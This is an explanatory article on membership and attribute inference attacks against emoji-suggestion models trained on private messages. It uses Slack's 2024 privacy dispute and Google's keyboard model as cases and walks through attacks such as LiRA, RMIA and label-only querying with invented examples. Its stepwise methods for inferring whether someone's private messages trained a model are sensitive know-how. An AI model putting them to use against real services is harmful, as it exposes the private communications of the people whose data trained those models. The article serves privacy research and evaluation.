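# Membership and attribute inference from the outputs of models trained on private data: the case of emoji suggestions

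## How emoji-suggestion models use private messages

Chat services and phone keyboards suggest emoji to their users, and companies train some of the models behind these suggestions on private messages. Such models can be attacked through membership inference and attribute inference. In both, the attacker cannot read the messages or inspect the model's internals, and can only give the model inputs and draw conclusions from its outputs. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular message, or a particular person's messages, were used to train the model. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to learn something unknown about a message or its author, such as a missing word or the author's job. Emoji suggestions are hard to attack because the model returns only an emoji.

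### The dispute over Slack

In May 2024, emoji suggestions became the subject of a public argument involving Slack, a workplace chat service owned by Salesforce. In its *Privacy Principles*, as they stood that April, Slack wrote that its systems analysed customer data ("messages, content, and files") to develop AI and machine-learning models, and it gave emoji suggestions as one of four example features. Organisations took part by default. To opt out, the owner of an organisation's workspace, its closed area on Slack, had to email the company with a prescribed subject line. Under the supplemental terms of 17 April 2024, customers also instructed Salesforce to process their data "to train models" for the services they could use (Slack, 2024).

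Corey Quinn of the firm Duckbill posted a screenshot of the opt-out passage and asked, with an expletive, what Slack was doing with people's direct messages. The post spread quickly. SecurityWeek's *User Outcry as Slack Scrapes Customer Data for AI Model Training* reports that several security chiefs were not surprised by the practice, but said customers should not have to do the work of opting out. heise online's *AI training with messages* pointed out that only organisations could opt out, not individual employees. Two TechCrunch reporters, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Slack’s Sneaky A.I. Training Policy*, asked why Slack needed customers' data in the first place if those who opted out would keep all the benefits of the shared models, as Slack promised.

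Some of the anger arose because many people mistakenly thought the opt-out passage was about Slack AI, a separate product Slack sold that used other companies' large language models to write summaries and answers. Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) called the viral claim erroneous for this reason, but the correction did not apply to the emoji models.

Slack replied mainly in a blog post. The current copy is dated 7 April 2025, though Stanford University IT dates the post to 17 May 2024. Slack (2025) said that it does not build its models in a way that would let them learn, memorise or reproduce customer data. It also said that the models never directly access the content of messages, and instead rely on "carefully derived numerical features", such as the time of the last message in a channel or the number of interactions between two people. Slack had a fair answer to the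 TechCrunch question: one customer's departure hardly matters, but the models get worse as more customers leave.

Slack's *Recommend API*, a September 2022 post by the company's engineers, describes these derived numbers more fully. The engineers replace the names of teams, users and channels with numeric IDs, and most of their features are counts of interactions. Where the topic of conversation matters, they run messages through an open-source embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. They merge these lists into one for the user and one for the channel, and keep only a number measuring how similar the two are. They do not use the lists themselves as features, because each roughly summarises the content of messages. The engineers concluded that a model built this way carries no risk of memorising messages.

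That post is about recommending people and channels and does not mention emoji. It does show that when Slack says its models do not access message content, it means that another program processes the text and Slack's model receives a number that is computed from the text and so still depends on the message.

### How the wording changed

TidBITS's *Slack AI Privacy Principles Generate Confusion and Consternation* traces the page at the centre of the dispute to October 2020 and partly defends Slack, arguing that the company had neglected the document rather than tried to fool anybody. In the earliest surviving version, titled *Privacy principles*, Slack said it might suggest reactions based on what other people with the same job title or similar workflows had used. An engineer might get the bug emoji, for reporting software faults, and someone in business development might get the handshake.

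By April 2024 Slack was describing a different design, based on the sentiment of the message and on emoji counts within one workspace. On 18 May 2024, the day after the blog post, it revised its *Privacy Principles* again. In the new version, Slack ruled out building generative models from customer data and limited the analysis of messages, content and files to "non-generative" models for features such as emoji and channel recommendations. It left in the promise that shared models could not "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data.

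Slack has since shortened this promise. An April 2026 copy of its *Privacy Principles* calls the models "predictive" and promises only that they could not reproduce customer data, without the words "learn" and "memorize". One of Slack's subdomains was still serving the 2024 wording in June 2026. Slack still analyzes messages and still accepts opt-outs by email, a process that *Slack AI Training Opt-Out Guide* (Martisiute, 2026) described in September 2026.

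Slack's current pages do not quite agree on whether customer data trains the emoji model. In its April 2026 principles, Slack says it analyses messages to develop the model. A help page stored in June 2026 lists emoji suggestions as a predictive model and describes most predictive models as "trained on aggregate data from multiple customers". Yet a table on the same page says, for every such shared model it lists, that no customer data is used for training. The table does not list emoji suggestions, so it is unclear whether the note covers them. The most likely explanation is that Slack does not count numbers derived from messages as customer data, though it does not say so explicitly. Its engineers wrote in 2022 that their training data was "scrubbed of customer data", although it included similarity scores computed from messages.

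### Three systems that suggest emoji

Three designs cover most of the ground. They differ in how much of a message reaches the model.

The **message classifier** is a hypothetical system. Of Slack's own descriptions, the one from 2020, which mentions patterns across people in similar jobs, comes closest to it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of answers, in this case assigning the text of a message to an emoji. The engineers start with a large training set from many organisations, in which each example pairs a message with a reaction somebody gave it, such as "The client signed!" with a party popper. During training, the model guesses an emoji for each message, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the emoji people chose more probable. Given a new message, the trained model computes a probability for every emoji it knows,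 and these probabilities are its confidence scores.

The user sees only the resulting suggestions. *Systems and methods for reacting to messages* (Eng, Aguirre-Giron and colleagues, 2021), a patent assigned to Slack, describes a small menu that opens when someone clicks on a message or hovers over it. The menu shows a few suggested reactions next to a button for the full set. In the patent, the suggestions come from settings and from how often people used each emoji before, but a classifier could fill the same menu.

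Slack has described a **count table** design since 2024, though it says only that its suggestions "might" work this way. An outside model, which Slack says has not been trained on Slack messages, labels the sentiment of a message. Slack's own model then uses only how often people in that workspace have used each emoji on messages with that label. Suppose that colleagues have reacted to positive messages with 180 party poppers, 150 thumbs-up and 70 rockets (the numbers are made up). The system will suggest those three emoji, in that order, for the next message labeled positive. It learns a set of counts from private messages, with no words in it, and each new reaction raises one count by one.

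*Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (Ramaswamy, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) describes the emoji-suggestion model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which then had more than a billion installs. The model takes the words a person has typed, from a vocabulary of 10,000, and outputs probabilities for 100 emoji and for a "no emoji" option. The keyboard shows a suggestion only if the probability of "no emoji" is below a threshold, so it may suggest an emoji after "Congrats" but not after "Congrats to".

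There is one more step before anything appears on the screen. Left alone, the model almost always put the most common emoji first, whatever the text was. Google therefore divided each probability by a power of the emoji's overall frequency:

score of emoji *i* = P̂(*i* | text) / P(*i*)^α

P̂(*i* | text) is the model's probability for the emoji given the typed words, P(*i*) is the emoji's share of the training data, and α sets the strength of the correction. The published examples use α = 0.7. In an invented example, a common emoji has a share of 0.20 and a probability of 0.30, while a rare one has a share of 0.01 and a probability of 0.10. The common emoji scores about 0.93 and the rare one about 2.5, so the rare one ranks higher. The correction improves the suggestions, but it also gives an attacker the closer link they need between the visible suggestion and the words typed.

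The production model's first suggestion was the right emoji about 26% of the time. Google trained it by federated learning, in which phones send back changes to the model while the typed text stays on the device. However, *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019), another Google keyboard paper, acknowledges that the risk of unintended memorisation remains.

### What an attacker is after

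The target model is the model under attack. A query is one input to the model together with its answer. The output space is the set of all answers the model can give, which is 100 emoji for the keyboard and at most a few thousand for any emoji system. An attacker has label-only access if they see the suggested emoji but not the confidence scores, as is normally the case for anyone using a chat service through its ordinary interface.

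Nobody appears to have published an attack on the outputs of a deployed emoji-suggestion model, so the following examples are invented. Suppose a company is planning a secret merger code-named Project Juniper. Someone writes "Juniper signs on Friday" in a private channel, and a dozen colleagues react with a duck emoji as an inside joke. The message and its reactions are then used to train a message classifier. A rival who has heard the code name types the same sentence into its own workspace and is offered a duck emoji, but "Willow signs on Friday" and "Aspen signs on Friday" both produce a handshake. The difference is evidence that the Juniper sentence was in the training set. Inferring this from the model's outputs is called membership inference, and it required the rival to already have the sentence or a good guess at it.

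To illustrate attribute inference, suppose Dana has written "I'm moving to the ___ office in June" in a private channel, and a colleague knows every word except the city. The colleague tries the sentence with each of the twelve cities where the company has offices. The model suggests a fish for Lisbon and a waving hand for the other eleven, because Dana's team happened to react to the original message with a fish. The colleague concludes that Dana is moving to Lisbon. This inference could be wrong, since the model may have learned to link Lisbon with fish from other people's messages, and a careful attacker has to rule that out.

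Verbatim extraction differs from both attacks in that the attacker gets a model to output training data word for word. Models that generate text can leak data this way, but a model that can only output emoji cannot, whatever it has memorised. Here, a model has memorised a record if it behaves differently on that record because the record was in its training set, as the classifier does with the duck.

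This is why the change in Slack's wording matters. Slack has removed the word "memorise" from its principles, and a promise that a model could not memorise customer data goes much further than a promise that it could not reproduce the data. The weaker promise covers only extraction, and an emoji model satisfies it almost automatically. However, a June 2026 copy of Slack's *AI Principles* says that its models' outputs "cannot be linked to data from a specific customer". Membership inference could test that claim if it were applied to a whole organisation's data instead of a single message.

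Slack's engineers have worried about leaks that involve no message text. *Building a Generic Recommender System API with Privacy-First Design*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML of a podcast with two of the engineers, reports that the team scrapped a feature in internal testing because it could indirectly indicate that two people were messaging each other.

### Who might attack, and what they can see

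The attacker could be a colleague, another customer of the same service, or an outsider who signs up for an account. The attacker's access depends on the system.

| Attacker | Message classifier | Count table | Keyboard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in the same workspace | Can post any text and see the suggestions | Can see suggestions based on the whole workspace's counts | Can type any text on a phone with the keyboard |
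| Customer of the same service | Can do the same from another workspace | Cannot reach another organisation's table | Same |
| Outsider with an account | Can do the same after opening a workspace | Cannot reach it | Same; installing the keyboard is enough |

The colleague is the most dangerous of the three, mostly because the colleague already knows the names, the projects, and how people in the company write. The colleague is also the only one who can query the count table. Slack does not say whether reactions in private channels feed the counts behind everyone else's suggestions. If they do, the suggestions depend partly on conversations that the colleague is not allowed to read.

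The keyboard is the exception to label-only access because its model runs on the phone. Someone with the technical skill to extract the model from the app could read all its confidence scores, while everyone else sees only one emoji or a short row of them.

A model that can only answer with an emoji may still leak information about private messages, even though a single answer is too small to hold one word of them. A choice among 100 emoji carries at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, while picking one word from the keyboard's 10,000-word vocabulary takes about 13.3 bits.

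## Testing whether a message was in the training data

The rival who typed "Juniper signs on Friday" had little evidence that the message was in the training data. The model suggested a duck, but it suggested a handshake for similar sentences. Researchers have developed this kind of comparison into statistical tests with measurable error rates. Most of these tests use the model's confidence scores. An attacker with label-only access doesn't see those scores and has to compensate by making repeated queries.

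### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between the model's owner and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out as follows:

1. The owner draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains the target model on it.
2. The owner flips a coin. On heads, the owner picks a record from the training set. On tails, the owner picks a new record from the same population.
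3. The owner hands the record to the attacker and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The attacker queries the model and can also collect other records from the population.
5. The attacker guesses heads ("member") or tails ("non-member").

The game is nearly equivalent if the coin decides whether a given message goes into the training set. For the message classifier, the record includes the reaction, so the attacker starts with both the Juniper sentence and its true emoji, the duck.

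Because members and non-members come from the same population, an attacker can do better than guessing only by using the model. The game also excludes what a model reveals about people in general. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) make this point with medical data in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. A model that learns a real link between visible traits and a disease reveals something about everyone with those traits, including people whose records were never in the training set. Similarly, a classifier that suggests a party popper for "The client signed!" has learned a habit that thousands of people share, so the suggestion doesn't reveal any one person's message.

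The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker labels as members. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Most tests produce a score, and the attacker answers "member" when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, to evaluate a score without choosing a threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

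### Why training leaves a trace

Training works by reducing the model's loss, a number that is large when the model gives the true answer a low probability. The usual loss for a classifier is

loss = −log p

where p is the confidence score of the true emoji. If the model gives the duck a probability of 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. At 0.60 it is about 0.5. Training brings the loss down directly only for messages in the training set. For other messages, the loss falls only as far as they resemble the ones inside.

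A model overfits when its loss is much lower on training records than on new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible. They considered an attacker who answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. If the loss can never exceed some number B, then

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

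In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The attacker then guesses "member" whenever the model's top emoji is the true one, which requires no confidence scores. The attacker's advantage is the model's accuracy on training messages minus its accuracy on new ones. For example, if a classifier gets 45% of its training messages right and 26% of new ones (made-up figures), the advantage is 0.19.

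Models can also leak membership for reasons other than overfitting. Yeom and colleagues rigged a training program so that it added secret extra records, computed from the real ones with a key. The model behaved normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone with the key could check membership almost perfectly. A company is unlikely to sabotage its own model this way, but Carlini and colleagues found large differences among image classifiers trained without tampering too. Some had identical gaps between training and test accuracy, yet one was 100 times more vulnerable than another.

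This is partly because accuracy is a crude measure of overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. It correctly classified 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones, which suggests little overfitting. But its average loss on new images was 71 times its average loss on training images. Across their models, this ratio was closely related to how well a strong attack worked.

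Averages also hide the records that leak most. A model that does well on new messages in general can still have memorised a few odd ones, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate model often has to. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised a record's label, here its true emoji, by comparing training runs:

memorisation = P(right answer, trained with the record) − P(right answer, trained without it)

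Suppose 90% of training runs with the Juniper message produce a model that suggests the duck, and 1% of runs without it do. The memorisation score is the difference, 0.89. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed level such as 0.5.

The argument depends on the data having a long tail. Many messages belong to common types, such as thanks or lunch plans, but a good share belong to types so rare that the training set has only one example of each. A training program cannot determine from one example whether the type will recur. The duck may be a one-time joke, or the team may react to Juniper messages with ducks for months. A program that ignores every one-off example will get all the recurring jokes wrong, and a long-tailed population has enough of these to reduce accuracy noticeably. To be as accurate as possible, the program has to memorise the one-off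 examples, including those that turn out to be useless.

Feldman quantifies this for a population with 50,000 types, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In a training set of 50,000 records, about 17% are the only one of their type. A program that does not fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% when there are ten possible answers.

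Memorising an odd reaction to a common message would make a model's suggestions worse. If one person answers "Thanks!" with a duck and thousands answer with a heart, the model should suggest the heart. Memorisation helps most with unusual messages. In workplace chat, these often contain code names and private jokes, so they are often the messages their authors would least like to see leak.

Carlini and colleagues put 1,000 unusual images into a training set of 50,000. They found that images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than typical ones, and images with random, mostly wrong labels were much easier still. An emoji that doesn't fit its message, such as a duck on a sentence about signing a contract, is close to a wrong label.

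Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) show in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that memorization can extend beyond labels. They describe two simplified tasks, one of them predicting the next symbol in a sequence, in which every sufficiently accurate model must hold nearly all the information in a large part of its training records, including details irrelevant to the task. This again happens because some types of record appear only once, and no program can determine from a single example which details matter. The proof assumes that the types are independent of one another, which is not true of real language. It also does not show that an attacker could extract the information efficiently.

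*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of Feldman's theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that the theory is supported for both images and text, but that it is unclear how far proofs that memorisation is necessary extend to more typical datasets.

Leakage also depends on the type of classifier. In *The Hidden Cost of Modeling P(x)*, Makroo, Kasa and colleagues compared text classifiers on nine datasets and found the most leakage in those that model the probability of the text and the label together. An emoji classifier that models only the probability of an emoji given the text avoids that particular weakness.

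### A threshold on the loss

The cheapest test takes one query. The attacker enters the message, reads the confidence score p of the true emoji, and computes

score = −loss = log p

The attacker classifies a message as a member of the training data if its score is above a threshold. The attacker needs only the message, its true emoji, and some other messages from the same population to choose a sensible threshold.

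The test can mistake an easy message for a training message, because a model will confidently suggest a heart for "Thanks so much!" whether or not that exact message was in its training set. Carlini and colleagues ran the test on an image classifier and found it right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where an attacker should be most confident that an image is a member, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly classified every image as a non-member. The test is therefore good at showing that a record was not used in training, but close to useless for confirming that it was.

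Recent papers no longer judge attacks by their average accuracy, mainly because it doesn't show whether an attack can identify a few people with certainty. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real harm.

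False alarms matter to the attacker too. A rival testing 10,000 candidate sentences, none of them in the training set, gets 500 false alarms at a false positive rate of 5% and about 10 at a rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.1%, the loss threshold found none of the members. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) reports the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.61 and near-chance results at low false positive rates. By 2026 this measure was the convention, and *LeakBoost* (2026) follows it, giving the AUC only as a supplement.

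### Comparing with reference models

The attacker can do better by finding out how a model behaves on records it did and did not train on. For this the attacker trains reference models, which older papers call shadow models. Shokri and colleagues introduced the method in 2016. For the message classifier, it would go like this:

1. Collect messages and reactions that resemble the target's training data, and train several reference models on different samples of them.
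2. Query each reference model with messages from its own training sample and with messages from outside it.
3. Label each set of confidence scores "in" or "out", which is possible because the attacker chose the samples.
4. Train an attack model on these labelled scores, with a separate one for each true emoji.
5. Query the target model with the message in question and pass its confidence scores to the attack model.

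The score is the attack model's estimate of the probability of membership:

score = P(member | all confidence scores, true emoji)

The attacker needs to query the target model only once per message, and most of the effort goes into training the reference models. A system with 100 emoji would also need 100 attack models, one for each, and the model for the duck emoji might have few examples to train on. Attackers without suitable data can generate some by repeatedly querying the target model with artificial records and keeping those it classifies with high confidence.

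In early tests, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% on models that Google's cloud service trained on 10,000 shopping records. But when Carlini and colleagues tried it in 2021 on a model that generalised well, it found 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its weakness is that it uses one attack model for all messages with the same true emoji, so it treats easy and hard messages alike.

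*Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018) suggested comparing the target model's loss on a record, here a message, with the losses of reference models on the same record. The comparison is needed because one record's influence on a model that generalises well is small and differs from record to record.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, builds on this idea:

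1. The attacker trains reference models on random samples of messages, with the target message in half of the samples.
2. The attacker queries each reference model with the target message and converts the true emoji's confidence score p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the log-odds from models trained with the message, and another to those from models trained without it.
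4. The attacker queries the target model and computes its log-odds t in the same way.

The score is then the likelihood ratio

Λ = (density of t among models trained with the message) / (density of t among models trained without it)

LiRA uses log-odds because raw confidence scores bunch up near 0 and 1, while log-odds roughly follow a bell curve. It approximates the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on the exact ratio catches at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate.

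This approximation takes a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues mostly used 256 reference models, though the gains tapered off beyond 64. The attacker can use one set of models to test many messages, as long as each message is in half of the models' training sets. If the attacker learns of a new message later, they have to train the models again.

To avoid this, the attacker can use an offline version, training every reference model without the message. The score is then 1 − P(Z > t), where Z follows the normal distribution for absent messages. Carlini and colleagues reported that this version lost at most a fifth of the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives, but others have not matched that result. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, got much weaker results with the original code. In Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 tests, the offline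 version found about a third as many members as the full attack.

The attacker's reference data need not overlap with the target's training set, but the attack is weaker if the data comes from a different kind of population. This again favours the colleague, because they have years of the company's own messages to train on.

### A worked example

Suppose the attacker has trained reference models for the Juniper message. Without it in training, the log-odds of the duck have a mean of 0, and with it they have a mean of 2. The standard deviation is 1 in both cases. (These are made-up numbers for easy arithmetic. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and a real duck would start much lower.) The target model returns log-odds of 2.5. The likelihood ratio is

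Λ = e^(−(2.5 − 2)²/2) / e^(−(2.5 − 0)²/2) = e^(3.125 − 0.125) = e³ ≈ 20

The observation is about 20 times as likely if the message was in the training set as if it was not. In the game, where a coin flip makes both cases equally likely, the attacker can be about 95% sure that the message was in the training set. Outside the game, most candidate messages were never in the training set, so the same ratio leaves the attacker much less certain.

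Now suppose the log-odds for "Thanks!" with a heart average 2.5 when the message is not in the training data and 2.7 when it is. The same reading of 2.5 then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which is almost no evidence either way. A threshold on the loss cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, because the loss is the same in both.

If every message behaved like the Juniper one, the AUC would be Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For scores with equal spread, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, give the true positive rate at any chosen false positive rate:

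true positive rate = Φ(κ − Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate))

Here κ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, which is 2 in this example.

| Threshold on the log-odds | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The advantage is greatest at a threshold of 1, where it is 0.68. Despite the AUC of 0.92, an attacker who tolerates one false alarm in a thousand misses 86% of the members. These include the Juniper message, whose score of 2.5 is below the required threshold of 3.09.

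The attacker also has to set the threshold without knowing which messages were in the target's training set. Jebreel and Sánchez criticise earlier evaluations for using that knowledge to choose it. They instead took thresholds from reference models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% on a CIFAR-10 model trained to avoid overfitting. The actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. The bottom row of a table like this one is therefore hard to reach in practice, even with 256 reference models.

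### Getting by with one or two reference models

RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh and colleagues, replaces most of the reference models with comparisons between messages. The attacker starts with the target message x and computes how far the target model's confidence in its true emoji, p(x), exceeds the average confidence of the reference models, p̄(x). The attacker then does the same for many other messages z that were not in the training set, and compares:

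LR(x, z) = [p(x) / p̄(x)] / [p(z) / p̄(z)]

score = share of comparison messages z for which LR(x, z) ≥ γ

The number γ, which is at least 1, is the minimum factor by which x must win a comparison for it to count. Suppose the target model gives the duck a probability of 0.60 on the Juniper message and the reference average is 0.05, a ratio of 12. On "Lunch at noon?" the target model gives the true emoji 0.30 and the reference average is 0.25, a ratio of 1.2, so the Juniper message wins that comparison by a factor of 10. If it wins 990 of 1,000 comparisons, its score is 0.99. With γ = 1, a threshold of 0.99 gives an expected false positive rate of 1%.

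The comparisons correct for a target model that is more confident than the reference models about every message. The extra confidence raises the ratio for members and non-members alike, so it cancels out.

In principle, p̄(x) should average over models trained with x and models trained without it. To save work, the attacker can use only models trained without x and scale the average up, because training on a message usually raises its probability. The attacker can then use one existing reference model to test every message.

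With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.53 for offline LiRA. With 127 reference models, RMIA's AUC rose only to 0.72. More models still help when false positives must be rare. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the true positive rate rose from 1.2% with one model to 4.2% with 127. Using one reference model therefore works well for testing whether a model leaks, but less well for determining whether a particular message was in its training data.

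Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is the stronger attack when computing power is unlimited. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ranked RMIA higher, while *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* found LiRA strongest with 256 reference models. Niu and colleagues combined the two. They kept LiRA's likelihood ratio, which also accounts for a model's log-odds varying less when the record was in training, and compared it across records as RMIA does. They also took into account the size of the difference in each comparison. With 254 reference models and no false positives, their attack found about a quarter more members than the better of the two older attacks. These rankings come mainly from image classifiers and could be different for short messages.

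### From one message to all of one person's

An attacker may care less about one sentence than about whether any of Dana's messages were in the training set. *SoK* (2022), a survey of games like the one above, describes a version in which the attacker decides whether a person's whole collection of records was in the training set. According to the survey, this is easier than deciding about a single record, because the attacker can combine evidence from many records.

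The simplest way to add it up is to multiply the likelihood ratios of the separate messages, or equivalently to sum their logarithms:

score for a person = log Λ₁ + log Λ₂ + … + log Λₙ

*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses a similar product of membership probabilities, and lists majority voting, averages and medians as alternatives.

Combining many weak signals can produce a strong one. Suppose each of Dana's messages shifts the log-odds by 0.2 standard deviations. The AUC for one message is about 0.56, barely better than guessing. If the messages are independent, the separation κ grows with the square root of their number, so 100 messages give κ = 0.2 × √100 = 2, the same as the single Juniper message. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate rises from 0.2% for one message to 14% for 100 messages and 82% for 400.

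Real messages are not independent. Dana repeats herself, and the same few colleagues react to her in the same few ways, so 400 messages provide less evidence than 400 unrelated ones would. An attacker who ignores this will be overconfident in the result.

The attacker may not have Dana's exact messages either. The standard test counts a near-copy of a training record as a non-member. In *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, Tao and Shokri (2024) found that the AUC fell by 20% when they tested image classifiers with mirror images of the original pictures. In one news text, blanking out a single word cut the membership score from 1.8 to 1.0. They propose testing whether any record within a chosen range was in the training set, such as all close variants of a sentence. If the range is everything one person has written, the test checks whether any of that person's writing was in the training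 set. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack against Metric Embedding Learning* (2022) likewise assumes an attacker who may have only other samples from the same person. A colleague who has read Dana's public posts for years has many such samples.

The same sum works for a whole organisation, so an outsider could use it to test Slack's claim about data from specific customers, but would need a large sample of one customer's messages and reactions, which few people outside the organisation have.

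## What repeated queries reveal when the only output is an emoji

The number of queries an attacker with label-only access needs depends on how the service picks its answer and whether the model changes over time.

### The information limit

One answer chosen from *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so *q* answers carry at most *q* × log₂ *k* bits. The limit per answer is 6.6 bits for the keyboard's 100 emoji and about 11.3 bits for a model that can suggest 2,600. Showing the three best suggestions out of 100 in ranked order raises the limit to 19.9 bits per query.

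Real answers carry much less information, because the attacker can predict most of them. For example, if the attacker assigns a 95% probability to a sentence producing a handshake emoji and 5% to it producing a duck, the answer carries 0.29 bits on average.

Restricting the output to an emoji offers little protection, because it limits only what each query reveals, and an attacker can usually make many queries. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so one bit can settle it. The four words of "Juniper signs on Friday", drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, amount to about 53 bits, and eight answers from a model with 100 emojis can carry the same amount. In practice, nobody could recover the sentence in eight queries. The obstacle is finding eight inputs whose answers together distinguish every possible four-word sentence, rather than the small number of possible outputs.

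The attacker's choice of inputs matters more, because the attacker learns by seeing which changes to the input change the suggested emoji. A thousand random sentences would mostly show which emoji people like in general. The rival in the Juniper example learned more from three sentences that differed only in the code name.

A deterministic model always suggests the same emoji for the same input, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The attacker has to change the input or wait for the model to change. Repetition helps only if the service picks its suggestions partly at random.

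### When the service picks its answers at random

Suppose a service samples its suggestions, so that an emoji with a confidence score of 0.30 appears 30% of the time. If someone repeats the same query many times, the share of answers showing that emoji approaches its hidden score.

The cost depends on how small a difference the attacker needs to detect. Take a message for which the duck's probability is 0.30 if the message was not in the training data and 0.35 if it was (invented numbers). The attacker wants to be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case. The number of independent queries this takes is roughly

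n ≈ [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two probabilities, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. The result is about 950 queries. The attacker counts the ducks and answers "member" if there are more than 308.

Halving the gap between the two probabilities roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, so telling 0.30 from 0.325 takes about 3,700 queries. Larger gaps take fewer. If training raises the duck emoji's probability from 0.05 to 0.60, six queries are enough, and the attacker answers "member" if at least two return a duck.

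The attacker still needs reference models to find out what the two probabilities should be. Repeating a query removes only sampling noise. Two models trained on slightly different data give the same message different scores, and querying the target model more times does not reduce that variation.

Judging by their descriptions, none of the three example systems samples its suggestions. A company that randomised its suggestions for variety would make this attack possible.

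Large language models normally sample their words, so researchers have tried repeated queries on them. For each word in a text, Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, give a model the preceding text, ask for the next word many times, and record how often the true word comes up. Exact matches are rare in a large vocabulary, so one version of the attack gives partial credit for words with a similar meaning. On one open model, the results kept improving up to about 30 samples per word. On GPT-4.1-mini, which can also return its probabilities, the attack still worked without them, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.94 when they were used.

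In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) combine similar estimates into a likelihood for the whole text. They then measure how that likelihood changes when they put known training texts, or texts known to be outside the training data, in front of it. On three commercial models, they identified an average of 42% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, ranging from 22% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 67% on GPT-5-Chat. They took only ten samples per word to save money, although on an open model the attack kept improving up to about 70 samples per word. Even with ten, a 32-word passage takes roughly 960 queries.

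These figures probably overstate how well the attacks work. In the tests on commercial models, the members were Wikipedia texts about events of 2015 and 2016, and the non-members were about events of 2025. Unlike in the membership game, the two groups do not come from the same population, so an attack could do well partly by distinguishing older events from newer ones. An attacker also has less to measure with an emoji model, since each message has only one true emoji, while a 32-word passage has 32 words to test.

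### Changing the message until the answer changes

An attacker has to vary the input to attack a deterministic model. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, separated by decision boundaries. Training tends to leave the training records further from these boundaries than new records, so the attacker can look for signs of membership by measuring how much a record must change before the answer changes.

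For the simplest kind of two-answer classifier, this distance is as good as the confidence score. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a number *s*. Then

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

distance to the boundary = s / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every input, the distance ranks inputs exactly as the confidence does. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, expected something similar to hold for deep neural networks, and tested two ways of exploiting it.

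One way to infer membership is to submit altered copies of an example. For an image, the attacker rotates it by a few degrees or shifts it by a pixel or two, and notes which copies the model still gets right. A small attack model, tuned on a reference model, predicts from this pattern whether the original was in the training data.

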